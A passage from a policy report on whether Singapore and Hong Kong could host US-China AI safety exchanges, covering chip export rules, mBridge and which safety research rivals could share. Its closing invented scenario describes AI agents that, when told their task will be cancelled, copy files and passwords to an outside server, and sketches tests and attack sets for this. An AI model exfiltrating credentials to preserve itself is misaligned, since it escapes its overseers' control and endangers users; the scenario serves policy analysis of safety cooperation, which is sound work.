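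A sale to Meta threatens Beijing much more than a safety test would. But a Chinese developer sending an unreleased model to a laboratory in Singapore would face the same question about exporting technology, and after Manus its lawyers would want written permission first. Its staff might also need permission to travel. An executive at the data company Bright Data told Ang that researchers at some of its Chinese customers cannot leave the country without telling the government.

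### Nineteen days without Anthropic's strongest models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access returned on 1 July. Singapore had done nothing to prompt the order, but it applied to Singaporeans too. Ang warned a week later that the country could lose access to the most powerful models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

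The order exposed a weakness in how outsiders test such models. A testing institute seldom has a copy of a closed model, so it sends questions over the internet to the developer's computers and records the answers. If access stops during testing, the institute keeps the answers it has but cannot repeat a strange result or check whether the developer has fixed a fault. The order also came only three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and testers are most useful in the first weeks after a release.

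Singapore's agreement with Anthropic in October did not remove this risk, since a company cannot promise access that its own government forbids. An institute could keep working during such an order by hiring American citizens. But a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust a laboratory where only the Americans could see the evidence in an emergency.

An order like the one in June could not take away Singapore's existing copies of models that anyone can download. Singapore ran the second joint test of the safety institutes' network on two such models. Many of the leading Chinese models are free to download, so Singapore has more dependable access to them than to the strongest American models, even though it works much more closely with the American government than with the Chinese government on testing.

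### Where the chips went

In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales but only 1 per cent of the chips in use, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because sellers ship them straight to their destinations. This is ordinary practice for multinational companies, but it makes it easier to hide where the chips end up.

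In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The case depended on whether buyers had lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Singapore's export law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, largely follows lists that groups of countries have agreed on. The government does not enforce controls that the United States imposes alone, but lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore whichever country's rules the lie was meant to get around.

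The largest case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed channelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Indonesian officials who raided its local subsidiary found unused server racks with the chips missing.

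American inspectors visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025 and checked its goods, its documents and how it was using the equipment. Singapore's police later gave a former Megaspeed executive a stern warning for providing inaccurate information, and the authorities barred her from returning. Singapore's home affairs ministry, however, said that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help its investigation despite repeated requests (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The ministry particularly wanted help with Super Micro, an American server maker.

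### The American rules of November 2026

Megaspeed became a political scandal in Washington in November 2026. Soon afterward, the Commerce Department announced a rule that had two main consequences for Singapore.

Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent access to them over the internet from data centres in other countries. Under the rule, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, which here includes Hong Kong. Officials decide each application individually. Systems that recommend products or videos to customers are exempt.

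Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

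Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the American export system.

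Garekar wrote that renting computing power to Chinese companies had been legal until then. Morrison Foerster is more cautious and says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements. A Singapore operator that thought it had followed the law may still face questions about what it did before November.

The rule came from the same part of the US government as the AI talks with China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had proposed the incident channel, said in his 20 November interview about military AI that remote access to chips "has been curtailed", AsiaOne reported. The US government evidently sees no contradiction in discussing safety directly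 with Beijing while restricting what Chinese companies can do in third countries.

### Singapore's response

Singapore has not announced a new export control law. Its ministries said they were studying the American rule and seeking "trusted access" to chips for local companies. Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, and promised firm action against anyone who used the country to get around the controls. He also said Singapore was not there to enforce other countries' export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026).

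That distinction exists in law but makes little practical difference. Singapore's officers will not seize a server merely because an American rule forbids its sale, but the government will let American inspectors in and expects companies to obey other countries' export rules. For a Chinese customer that loses its computing power, the effect is much the same whichever government made the decision.

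On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation with the new rules and said he wanted the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". He also said that US officials want to know who is using a chip as well as where it is, because the user may be on another continent (Garekar, 2026, *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*).

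Helberg did not describe the standard in detail, but this gives some idea of what "trusted" means here. An operator would have to know its customers, including who ultimately owns them, and presumably be able to prove it to American officials. This is a sensible way to stop chip smuggling. But a Chinese developer would want a different kind of trust from a laboratory testing its unreleased model. It would want assurance that no outsider, especially no American official, can find out more than it has agreed to show.

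### Two coalitions

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025. It offers its partners privileged access to chips, minerals and computing power, according to Voronoi's *The AI Cold War* (2026). Singapore signed the founding declaration that month, along with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Israel.

China's answer was the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, which aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) notes that Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses.

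China has invited Singapore, which was not a founder, to take part. In September the digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had no common view on either coalition. Singapore would therefore consider the invitation alongside its other dealings with China, according to CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026). There is no public sign that it has decided since.

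Singapore is therefore inside the American coalition and has an open invitation to the Chinese one. It could join both, as Kazakhstan has. *WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) argues that states will not choose sides because they depend on different countries for different things, from minerals to legal rules. That describes Singapore well, since it uses American chips and its national language model is built on Alibaba's.

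Membership in Pax Silica has not brought Singapore much protection so far. Singapore had been a member for eleven months when Washington put it on the same diversion list as Brazil and Indonesia, two founders of WAICO. The list reflected the movement of chips more closely than diplomatic ties. Neither coalition has both the United States and China as members, so neither looks like a place for American and Chinese testers to work together.

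### "Open" to American and Chinese technology

Wong visited China in the week the American rule took effect. On 21 November, after meetings with Xi and Premier Li Qiang, he said that Singapore wanted "to be a place that is open", where companies could show and use technologies from different countries. He gave self-driving cars as an example, according to Yew (2026) in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. Wong accepted that some separation might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end technology, but hoped to keep other fields open.

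The most advanced AI models are among the most sensitive and high-end technologies, so Wong's exception covers much of what safety testers would want to examine. The maker of a self-driving taxi can also put the finished product on public roads without sharing its software, whereas a developer that submits a model for a serious safety test may have to reveal abilities and faults unknown outside the company.

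The visit did produce a result useful for safety, a completed comparison of Singapore's and China's AI governance frameworks that shows where their requirements correspond. Singapore's IMDA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology carried it out. Singapore had already compared its AI Verify testing framework with NIST's risk framework. Companies can use the two comparisons to avoid duplicating compliance work. Together, the comparisons also give American and Chinese officials a rough guide to how their frameworks correspond, made by a third party from published documents. Li and Wong both welcomed the China comparison and discussed the need for international coordination on AI safety, according to Singapore's foreign ministry.

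Chinese officials have directed their public criticism of the chip rule at Washington. On 17 November China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The same day Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reported the Singapore ministries' statement without comment. That week China and Singapore started negotiations to upgrade their free trade agreement. Beijing may understand that Singapore had little choice, or it may be waiting to see how many Chinese companies lose their rented computing power in February.

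### Does compliance keep the hub usable?

Some people in Singapore see the American rule as an opportunity. Debets (2026), in *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, argues that companies that learn to comply will improve their competitive position and get a head start in becoming trusted traders. The same argument applies to the country as a whole, because without American chips and models Singapore would have much less to offer anyone, including Chinese companies. If Washington decided that Singapore tolerated evasion, it could downgrade the country's export status, and without advanced computers Singapore would be of little use as a neutral hub.

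The opposing view is that compliance gradually makes Singapore part of the American camp. Singapore has joined the American coalition, accepts American inspections, and may soon help write an American-backed standard for identifying who uses its data centres. Nothing suggests that Chinese inspectors have a similar role there. No single step amounts to taking sides, and most are reasonable responses to smuggling, but a Chinese developer will consider them all together.

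The evidence so far supports Debets on ordinary business. OpenAI committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million) to the country's AI industry in May 2026 and announced its first applied AI laboratory outside the United States. Tencent has expanded its investment there, and Chinese companies offer AI researchers with doctorates $150,000 to $273,000 a year to work in Singapore, according to Ang. These companies open offices to get customers and staff, which they can do without trusting Singapore with their secrets. The test will come in 2027, when the 90 days have run out and Chinese companies know how much computing power they can still rent.

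Safety testing needs stricter neutrality. If an American and a Chinese developer each agreed to let a laboratory in Singapore examine a model before release, both would need to know who could enter the building, copy the model, read the results or stop the work. The American inspectors who went to Megaspeed looked at documents as well as machines. With the same powers at the laboratory, they could come to count chips and learn what the Chinese developer was testing and when. The American developer would worry too, because China can use its laws to put pressure on laboratory staff who have family or business there.

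Obtaining chips is probably a bigger obstacle for a Singaporean laboratory than the size limit in the November rule, since testing a finished model normally takes far fewer than 750 chips. The laboratory would need an American licence for chips of its own. It could avoid this by renting from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose data centres in Singapore are exempt, but the unreleased Chinese model would then be running on an American company's computers.

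The November rule deleted a special export category for model weights, which the Biden administration had created and nobody had enforced. This makes it somewhat simpler in principle for an American developer to store a model at a foreign laboratory. However, American officials can still tell an individual company that it needs a licence, so they could issue another order like the one in June.

The two governments could solve most of this by giving permission in advance. Washington could license the laboratory's chips and agree on what its inspectors may look at. Beijing could approve the export of models for testing and promise not to question the laboratory's Chinese staff about their work. Singapore could then write both sets of promises into law. The four episodes do not rule out such an arrangement, but Singapore cannot create it alone. The arrangement would also depend on the official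 channel, so either government could withdraw its permission during a quarrel, when an independent laboratory would be most useful.

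## Hong Kong as a bridge between China and the West

Hong Kong is part of China, unlike Singapore, which is a separate country and can try to balance the two rivals. Britain returned the city to China in 1997, but American law treated it as separate from the mainland for more than two decades afterwards, which made it an attractive meeting point for both sides. Hong Kong's officials now say it can be a bridge for AI governance too. The best case for judging that claim is mBridge, a cross-border payment system that a neutral international body helped build there. It now carries mostly Chinese currency.

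### What separate status gave both sides

The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution since 1997, lets the city run its own customs, issue its own currency and keep the common-law courts it inherited from Britain. Hong Kong is a member of the World Trade Organization in its own right. English is an official language. People can move money in and out of the city freely, while Beijing controls how much capital crosses the mainland's border.

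A Western company could therefore sign a contract with a Chinese one under a legal system that its lawyers understood. Senior judges from Britain and Australia sat part-time on Hong Kong's highest court. Mainland companies could raise foreign capital without leaving Chinese territory. Arbitration in Hong Kong combined a familiar legal system with access to mainland courts. From October 2019, a party to an arbitration there could ask a mainland court to freeze its opponent's assets before the case ended, an option that parties arbitrating in Stockholm or Singapore did not then have.

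The United States recognised the arrangement in the Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992. As long as the city was sufficiently autonomous, American agencies would treat it separately from the mainland in trade, export controls and academic exchanges. An American company could ship some equipment to Hong Kong without the licence it would have needed for Shenzhen, just across the border. This only made sense if Hong Kong's customs officers could stop people from sending the equipment on to the mainland.

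### What Washington withdrew

On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. President Trump responded two weeks later with an executive order, published in the Federal Register (2020), which made it American policy "to suspend or eliminate different and preferential treatment for Hong Kong". In a letter to Congress released by the White House (2020), he wrote that the city no longer had enough autonomy to justify that treatment.

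The Commerce Department had already suspended Hong Kong's special licence exceptions. In December 2020 it stopped listing the city as a separate destination in the export regulations, so a shipment to Hong Kong now needs the same licence as a shipment to Beijing. The rules for China also apply to a Hong Kong laboratory that wants advanced American chips or unpublished technical data. Under the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, Hong Kong companies also count as Chinese.

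The order also affected academic exchanges, which Steptoe's *Assessing the Impacts of Executive Order 13936 on Hong Kong's Status* lists alongside sanctions, export controls and immigration. In it, Trump told officials to end the Fulbright scholarship programme for China and Hong Kong, and to stop the US Geological Survey's cooperation with an earth-science institute at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Though neither had much to do with security policing, both ended because Hong Kong's status under US law had changed.

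In August 2020 the US Treasury put 11 officials on its blocking list, including Carrie Lam, then the chief executive, and John Lee, then the security secretary and now the chief executive. In March 2025 the State Department announced sanctions on six more, including Paul Lam, the secretary for justice. The Hong Kong Autonomy Act, which Congress passed in 2020, also requires sanctions on foreign banks that knowingly conduct a significant transaction with someone sanctioned under the act, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order on Hong Kong Normalization*. Carrie Lam said in November 2020 that she had no bank account and kept piles of cash at home.

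Hong Kong's commercial law changed far less. Capital still moves freely, and the currency is still pegged to the US dollar. An American company can trade there much as before unless it needs a licence or a government partner, or has to deal with a sanctioned official.

### How mBridge works

The Bank for International Settlements, a Basel-based institution owned by central banks, opened an innovation centre in Hong Kong in 2019. That year the monetary authorities of Hong Kong and Thailand began experimenting with direct payments between their banking systems. The partners renamed the project mBridge in 2021, when the Hong Kong centre, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates and the digital currency institute of China's central bank joined.

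They wanted to replace correspondent banking, which is slow and expensive. A bank that has no direct relationship with a foreign bank usually sends money through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for one another. A payment may pass through several of them in different time zones, and each charges a fee. The Bank for International Settlements' *Project mBridge* (2022) cites a private estimate that transaction charges on cross-border payments came to about $120 billion in 2020.

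mBridge puts digital versions of several national currencies on one shared ledger, a record that the participating central banks maintain together. If a Thai company wants to pay a Chinese supplier, the payment can go like this:

1. The Thai company's bank obtains digital baht from the Bank of Thailand on the ledger.
2. It swaps the baht for digital yuan with another bank on the platform. The software completes both halves of the swap or neither, so neither bank can pay and then receive nothing.
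3. It sends the yuan straight to the supplier's bank in China.
4. The central banks' computers check the transaction and update the shared record, which makes the payment final.
5. The supplier's bank can exchange its digital yuan for ordinary money at the Chinese central bank.

Twenty commercial banks tested this with real money between 15 August and 23 September 2022. They made 164 transactions worth a little over $22 million, according to a press release from the Bank for International Settlements (2022). The sum was tiny by the standards of international trade, but the pilot settled payments for corporate customers and made the central banks work through each other's laws on privacy, currency and access to central bank money.

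The partners cooperated more closely on technical work than chambers of commerce or AI conferences usually have. They built their own ledger and later wrote a legal framework and rulebook for it. The Bank's Hong Kong centre chaired the steering committee, and four subcommittees divided the work. China's institute led on technology, Hong Kong's monetary authority on law, Thailand's central bank on policy and the Emirati central bank on business.

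The United States was never a full partner. When the Bank for International Settlements left the project, it listed the innovation centre of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York as one of 31 observers, along with the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the central banks of India and Brazil. Observers could follow the work, but the steering committee made the decisions. The case is therefore evidence about cooperation between China and an international institution in which Americans have influence, but much weaker evidence about cooperation between China and the US government.

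### Putin's endorsement

Correspondent banks check the payments they handle against sanctions lists and look for signs of money laundering. A system without them removes the layer through which the existing monetary order polices cross-border payments, as Kun Tian of the University of Kent explains in OMFIF's *China’s digital renminbi is running on two tracks* (2026). The banks on mBridge still have their own legal duties, and a foreign bank that helps a sanctioned party can still lose its access to dollars. But American officials would have fewer places to see or stop the payment.

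Another fear was that Russia and Iran would copy the system. Both belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, as do two of the project's partners, China and the Emirates. OMFIF's *Central banks' role in ring-fencing mBridge* (2024) raised the possibility that these partners would share the technology and expertise with them.

That worry became much harder to ignore in October 2024, when Vladimir Putin proposed a "BRICS Bridge" at a BRICS summit in Kazan. It would use technology comparable to mBridge's and make members' economies independent of the American-supervised financial system. Bloomberg's *BIS Debates Ending Project Eyed by Putin to Undermine Dollar* reported that central bankers and finance officials had discussed mBridge in Washington the same week, including the option of shutting it down. A senior policymaker told Bloomberg that it had been a mistake to let China have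 the upper hand in developing the platform.

On 31 October Agustín Carstens, the Bank's general manager, said the Bank was leaving mBridge. In *The future of finance* (Carstens, 2024), he said it had "graduated out" because the project was successful enough for its partners to continue alone, not for political reasons. He also said that mBridge was "not the 'BRICs bridge'", that sanctioned countries could not use the Bank's products, and that the platform was many years from being ready to operate.

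The Bank has handed over other projects, so the official reason may be partly true, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Carstens announced the exit about a week after Putin's proposal, and the project was still many years from operating, so it was not obvious that it no longer needed a neutral chair. Bouguelli and De Conti (2025), two economists who studied the platform, also concluded that geopolitical concerns probably influenced the decision.

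Nobody in these accounts identified a sanctioned party that had used mBridge. The possibility of such use was enough, much as a possible licence violation was enough for FIRST to suspend Huawei.

### mBridge without the Bank

The platform kept growing. Mu Changchun, head of the Chinese central bank's digital currency institute, said in 2026 that it had handled real transactions continuously since June 2024, according to Shanghai Securities News. Its transactions totaled nearly 500 billion yuan (roughly $70 billion) by the end of 2025. In July 2026 Bank of China made two transfers of more than $1.7 billion each, as Wu (2026) reported in *Chinese bank touts digital currency platform’s largest transfers yet*. Each was more than 75 times as large as the whole 2022 pilot.

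Outside estimates of the total include $55.49 billion, from Chhangani's *What to watch as China prepares its digital yuan for prime time*, and about $69 billion, from Tian in August 2026. Both put the digital yuan's share at around 95 per cent. Carstens may have meant something more demanding by "operating", but large companies were relying on mBridge within two years of his speech.

One large state bank told Shanghai Securities News that its fastest mBridge payment took seven seconds and that the platform cut its costs by more than half. PYMNTS's *China Takes On Swift With New Cross-Border Payment System* (2026) cites a June Financial Times report that preparations for a full commercial launch were well advanced. Forty-nine commercial banks, 21 of them foreign, had used the platform by then.

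Membership has tilted towards China since the Bank left. Macao, which like Hong Kong is a Chinese territory with its own currency, joined in June 2026 with 11 local banks. Caixin's *Macao Joins $56 Billion Central Bank Digital Currency Platform mBridge* (2026) called Macao the sixth member, but that count seems to include Saudi Arabia. The Saudi central bank told the Financial Times that it had stopped participating in May 2025, after completing a trial (*Kiffmeister’s #Fintech Daily Digest (20260920)*). Mongolia became a full member on 9 June, with a seat on the steering committee, according to its central bank (Bank of Mongolia, 2026). If the Saudis have left, three of the six remaining members are under Chinese sovereignty.

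The platform was built to connect many currencies, but it now works mainly as a faster way to move yuan, and China has by far the most at stake in how it develops. This doesn't mean that the Thai or Emirati central bank takes orders from Beijing, and each still controls its own currency on the platform.

The West probably also lost some information when the Bank left, because Americans no longer had a trusted colleague chairing the committee. The Bank put its effort into Project Agorá, a rival design that keeps correspondent banks and includes the New York Fed, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. According to Ledger Insights, a news service on banking technology, Agorá also lets each central bank control its own ledger, which may suit central banks that are reluctant to trust a shared platform with their currency. The two big currencies now have separate systems, and neither government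 has a vote in the other's.

When a neutral institution leaves a joint project, its partners keep what they learned. If an American institute wrote software for testing AI models with Chinese colleagues in Hong Kong and then left after a quarrel, the Chinese side could go on using and improving it. That would be a good outcome if the software tested whether models obey hidden instructions, but if it contained new attack methods, the institute would need to think about how the partnership might end before joining it.

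### The city's AI forums

On 2 December 2026 the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore held a forum in Hong Kong on AI cooperation and governance. Xie (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*, that speakers discussed topics ranging from global governance frameworks to industrial uses of AI, and that the organisers released several research findings.

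The host university's council chairman, Harry Shum, called Hong Kong an ideal platform for building a global consensus on AI governance, citing its stable legal system, international outlook and links to the mainland. Shum's own career connects Asia and the West, as he ran Microsoft's AI and research division before moving back to Asia. He also said that general principles had to become clear legal duties and practical standards.

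The justice secretary, Paul Lam, hosted a lecture at the forum on the rule of law and AI governance and made much the same case for the city. The US Treasury has sanctioned Lam. The sanctions do not stop Americans from listening to a speech, but unless they have since been lifted, a university lawyer in California would want to know who was paying for what before approving a trip to the forum. American officials have their own reasons to stay away. In 2023 Washington refused to let John Lee attend the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco, and Hong Kong sent its finance secretary instead.

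Xie's report names speakers from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore but no American participant. It is a short news report, so Americans may well have been in the audience. It mentions no joint test or agreement to share information about incidents. The forum shows that a Hong Kong university can usefully bring Tsinghua and a leading Singaporean university together, though Tsinghua's scholars already meet Americans directly through the Brookings talks.

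Hong Kong's government has put most of its AI money into industry. In *Hong Kong’s AI push needs a broader vision and more realistic goals* (Ip, 2026), Regina Ip, who convenes the chief executive's cabinet, lists HK$1 billion (about $128 million) for an AI research and development institute and HK$3 billion for an AI subsidy scheme. She called the city's total spending a pittance beside American investment. The government described the institute's work as research, turning research into products, and finding new uses for AI when it announced it in the 2025 budget. The institute could still test models for safety, but there is no public sign that this is a priority.

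The city's computing plans also depend on the mainland. Ip writes that in March the government granted 11 hectares to a company from Hebei province for a data centre that would multiply Hong Kong's computing power 36 times by 2032. A government-backed research centre led by the University of Science and Technology built the city's own language model on top of DeepSeek's model.

### American models and American testers

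A tester in Hong Kong has worse access to the leading American models than one in Singapore. OpenAI and Anthropic left the city off their lists of supported places when they began selling their models abroad. In July 2024, OpenAI started blocking developers in Hong Kong and the mainland who had been connecting to its models anyway. But Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to business customers in Hong Kong through its own cloud service. In September 2025, Anthropic also barred Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they are based.

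These are company policies, which the companies can change quickly. A developer could also give a Hong Kong university special access for research. But that access would be an exception, and an American company would have to defend it in Washington.

It is unclear whether any American developer or government agency has done AI safety work in Hong Kong. Academics there write papers with American colleagues, and staff of American companies attend conferences in the city, so some informal exchange is likely. A formal programme would be easier to find. The best-documented AI safety test with a Hong Kong connection is still the one that Ant's employees wrote and for which AlipayHK earned a certificate.

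### The bridge and who controls it

Supporters of the city point to its common law, widespread English and easy access to mainland researchers, a combination that is hard to find elsewhere. The high-speed train from central Shenzhen takes about 15 minutes. Americans can visit without a visa, and mainland engineers need a travel permit but not a foreign visa. The technology strategist Ruby Tong argues in *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling* (Tong, 2026) that the city can bridge AI ecosystems that are drifting apart. She wrote after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, which she saw as a warning about depending on one country's regulators.

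The local press makes a similar argument. South China Morning Post's *In the age of AI, Hong Kong’s strategy as a ‘superconnector’* (2026) praised the government for making AI "a central plank" of its economic plans. (Alibaba owns the newspaper, as the editorial mentions.) But Lee said in the same speech that the city would draw up its first five-year plan in tandem with the national one. Li (2026) quotes Paul Chan, the finance secretary, describing Hong Kong as "a strategic base for mainland AI enterprises looking to expand overseas". This is a sensible economic policy for a Chinese city, and it is openly meant to help mainland companies.

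Beijing's legal authority is a more serious obstacle than its economic plans. The 2020 security law created an office of mainland security officers in Hong Kong, and local courts have no jurisdiction over their official work. In March 2024, a local security law extended the definition of state secrets to some scientific and technological information. A Shenzhen engineer who described a flaw in an unreleased model to an American in Hong Kong would have to consider whether the flaw was a state secret and whether Chinese export law allowed the conversation. Because the limits of the secrets and export laws are unclear, people are likely to say less.

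Jonathan Sumption, a retired British judge who resigned from Hong Kong's highest court in June 2024, wrote that the rule of law there was "profoundly compromised" on any issue the government felt strongly about. The government rejected this, and other foreign judges stayed on. His criticism is consistent with the supporters' point about contracts, because the government seldom feels strongly about a commercial dispute such as a late shipment of machine parts. But it would surely feel strongly if a Chinese company's AI agents broke into an American hospital's computer systems, so the hospital would be unlikely to choose Hong Kong for the hearing.

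China has nevertheless chosen Hong Kong as a place to settle disputes between states. More than 30 countries signed the founding convention of the International Organization for Mediation there in May 2025, and its headquarters opened that October. The United States did not join. The organization could suit a dispute between China and a friendly developing country, but its location and founders make it an unlikely mediator between China and the United States.

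### Meeting on the other side's ground

Rivals sometimes meet on one side's territory. In 2026 Trump went to Beijing and Shenzhen, and Xi went to Washington. The American and Chinese ambassadors to Poland also held talks in Warsaw from 1958 to 1970, although Poland was a communist state allied with Moscow and both sides expected its security service to be listening. They mostly exchanged complaints, but in June 1962, when Beijing feared an invasion from Taiwan, the American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart that Washington would not support one.

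Washington wanted Beijing to hear that message and did not mind if the Poles and the Russians heard it too, so it did not need a neutral building. Many useful conversations about AI safety are similar. An American researcher in Hong Kong could explain how a published test works, learn what mainland engineers find difficult about it, and agree with them on the meaning of a technical term, and it would not matter much if a security officer read the notes.

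Hong Kong might be better than Singapore for some of these meetings. A mainland laboratory that would send only one senior person abroad may let ten junior engineers take the train to Hong Kong, and the junior engineers often run the tests. A university would be a better host than the government because American guests could avoid dealing with sanctioned officials. The organisers could alternate between Hong Kong and a city on the American side, so that neither country's participants always had to travel.

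Hong Kong is a poor place to share private incident details or unreleased models. An American company that brought its model there would first need to satisfy export rules written for China, and would then depend on Beijing's restraint once the model was there. A Chinese developer might still want its first outside test in Hong Kong, under familiar law and close to home. If the test questions and the model were both public, Americans could repeat the test without trusting the laboratory that ran it.

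## Three AI safety exchanges traced through each kind of intermediary

A test with public questions can go to Hong Kong or anywhere else, while a test with secret ones may never leave the developer's building. Before rivals choose someone to carry a piece of safety work, they need to know what it would give away. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which subjects rivals could work on at acceptable risk. They described four ways in which joint work could harm a country that took part:

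1. It could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, because some safety techniques also make models more capable.
2. It could improve the rival's AI more than the country's own.
3. It could expose secrets about something else. Two countries that studied how AI might attack their power grids would have to describe the grids.
4. It could give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

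### Which subjects are safer to share

Verification research did well against this list. It develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power was used to train it, and a check only has to confirm what the parties have agreed to disclose. The Open Skies Treaty similarly let countries photograph each other's territory from aircraft, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution. A partner could still plant a flaw in the checking tool to cheat later, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people who find bugs.

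Protocols also rated well, because written procedures mostly record what everyone involved already knows. The main danger is that politics will interfere with the science. A common definition of an AI incident would count as a protocol, and the United States and China have yet to publish one.

Shared infrastructure is harder because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Evaluations can be hard too, because testers try to draw out a model's full abilities to find the most harm it could do, and the developer can use the same techniques. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

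Bucknall and colleagues saw limited risk in writing a set of test questions together. Running a test together is riskier, because each side may need privileged access to the other's models and testing systems, and could tamper with them.

One precedent resembles a safety exchange between AI developers. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapon. A developer might likewise be able to explain a method for testing AI agents without revealing anything sensitive, but it could not share a collection of working attacks on them without doing so.

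The ranking is based on argument, not experiment. It leaves out the benefits of cooperation, and none of the paper's 22 authors gives a Chinese affiliation, so it is a better guide to what worries Western researchers than to what Beijing would refuse. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) makes the case for those benefits, arguing that competing laboratories that work together become invested in each other's safety. That seems more likely for two companies in California than for two whose lawyers discourage them from calling each other.

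Work from 2026 focuses more on incidents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks sharing incident information second in importance on its agenda but sixth for cost-effectiveness, and says that developers now learn many lessons from incidents in isolation. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), which tests its proposed triggers on ten incidents, adds a practical reason to share: some dangers appear only as a pattern across several developers' products, so no single developer can see them.

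Bengio and colleagues count some risk evaluations among the things rivals can share. They disagree with the 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues less than it seems, since Bucknall and colleagues thought rivals could safely work on tests for false or biased content and had doubts about subjects like hacking.

The danger of helping a rival catch up may have changed, however. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, cites a comparison from Stanford's AI Index in which users would prefer the best American model to the best Chinese one only about 55 per cent of the time. If the two sides are that close, each has something to learn from the other. But chat preferences are weak evidence of hacking ability, and American officials still want a lead, which Treasury Secretary Bessent called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according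 to AsiaOne.

### An invented failure in two laboratories

In this invented scenario, an American and a Chinese laboratory find the same failure in their AI agents in the same week. When an agent learns that someone is about to cancel its task, it sometimes copies its files and passwords to an outside server. Anyone who knows the right wording can trigger this. Both laboratories are selling affected models and preparing stronger ones, and neither knows of the other's discovery. The Chinese laboratory is on the Entity List but not on the Treasury's blocking list.

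They could share three things:

- **A bare warning** would say that agents have leaked passwords on being cancelled and that other developers should check theirs. It would not include the wording.
- **A test method meant for publication** would explain how to give an agent a fake password, cancel its task in several harmless ways, and count how often the password gets out.
- **A joint test** would run several hundred unpublished wordings, many of them working attacks, on both laboratories' unreleased models.

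American law probably allows the warning, and the exemption for standards work could cover the test method. The joint test would probably require a licence, at least for the working attacks.

Chinese law may be the bigger obstacle to a warning. Rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid anyone to give foreigners details of an undisclosed flaw, unless the foreigner makes the affected product. It is unclear whether a model's bad behaviour counts as a security flaw, but a cautious lawyer in Beijing would check before approving the warning.

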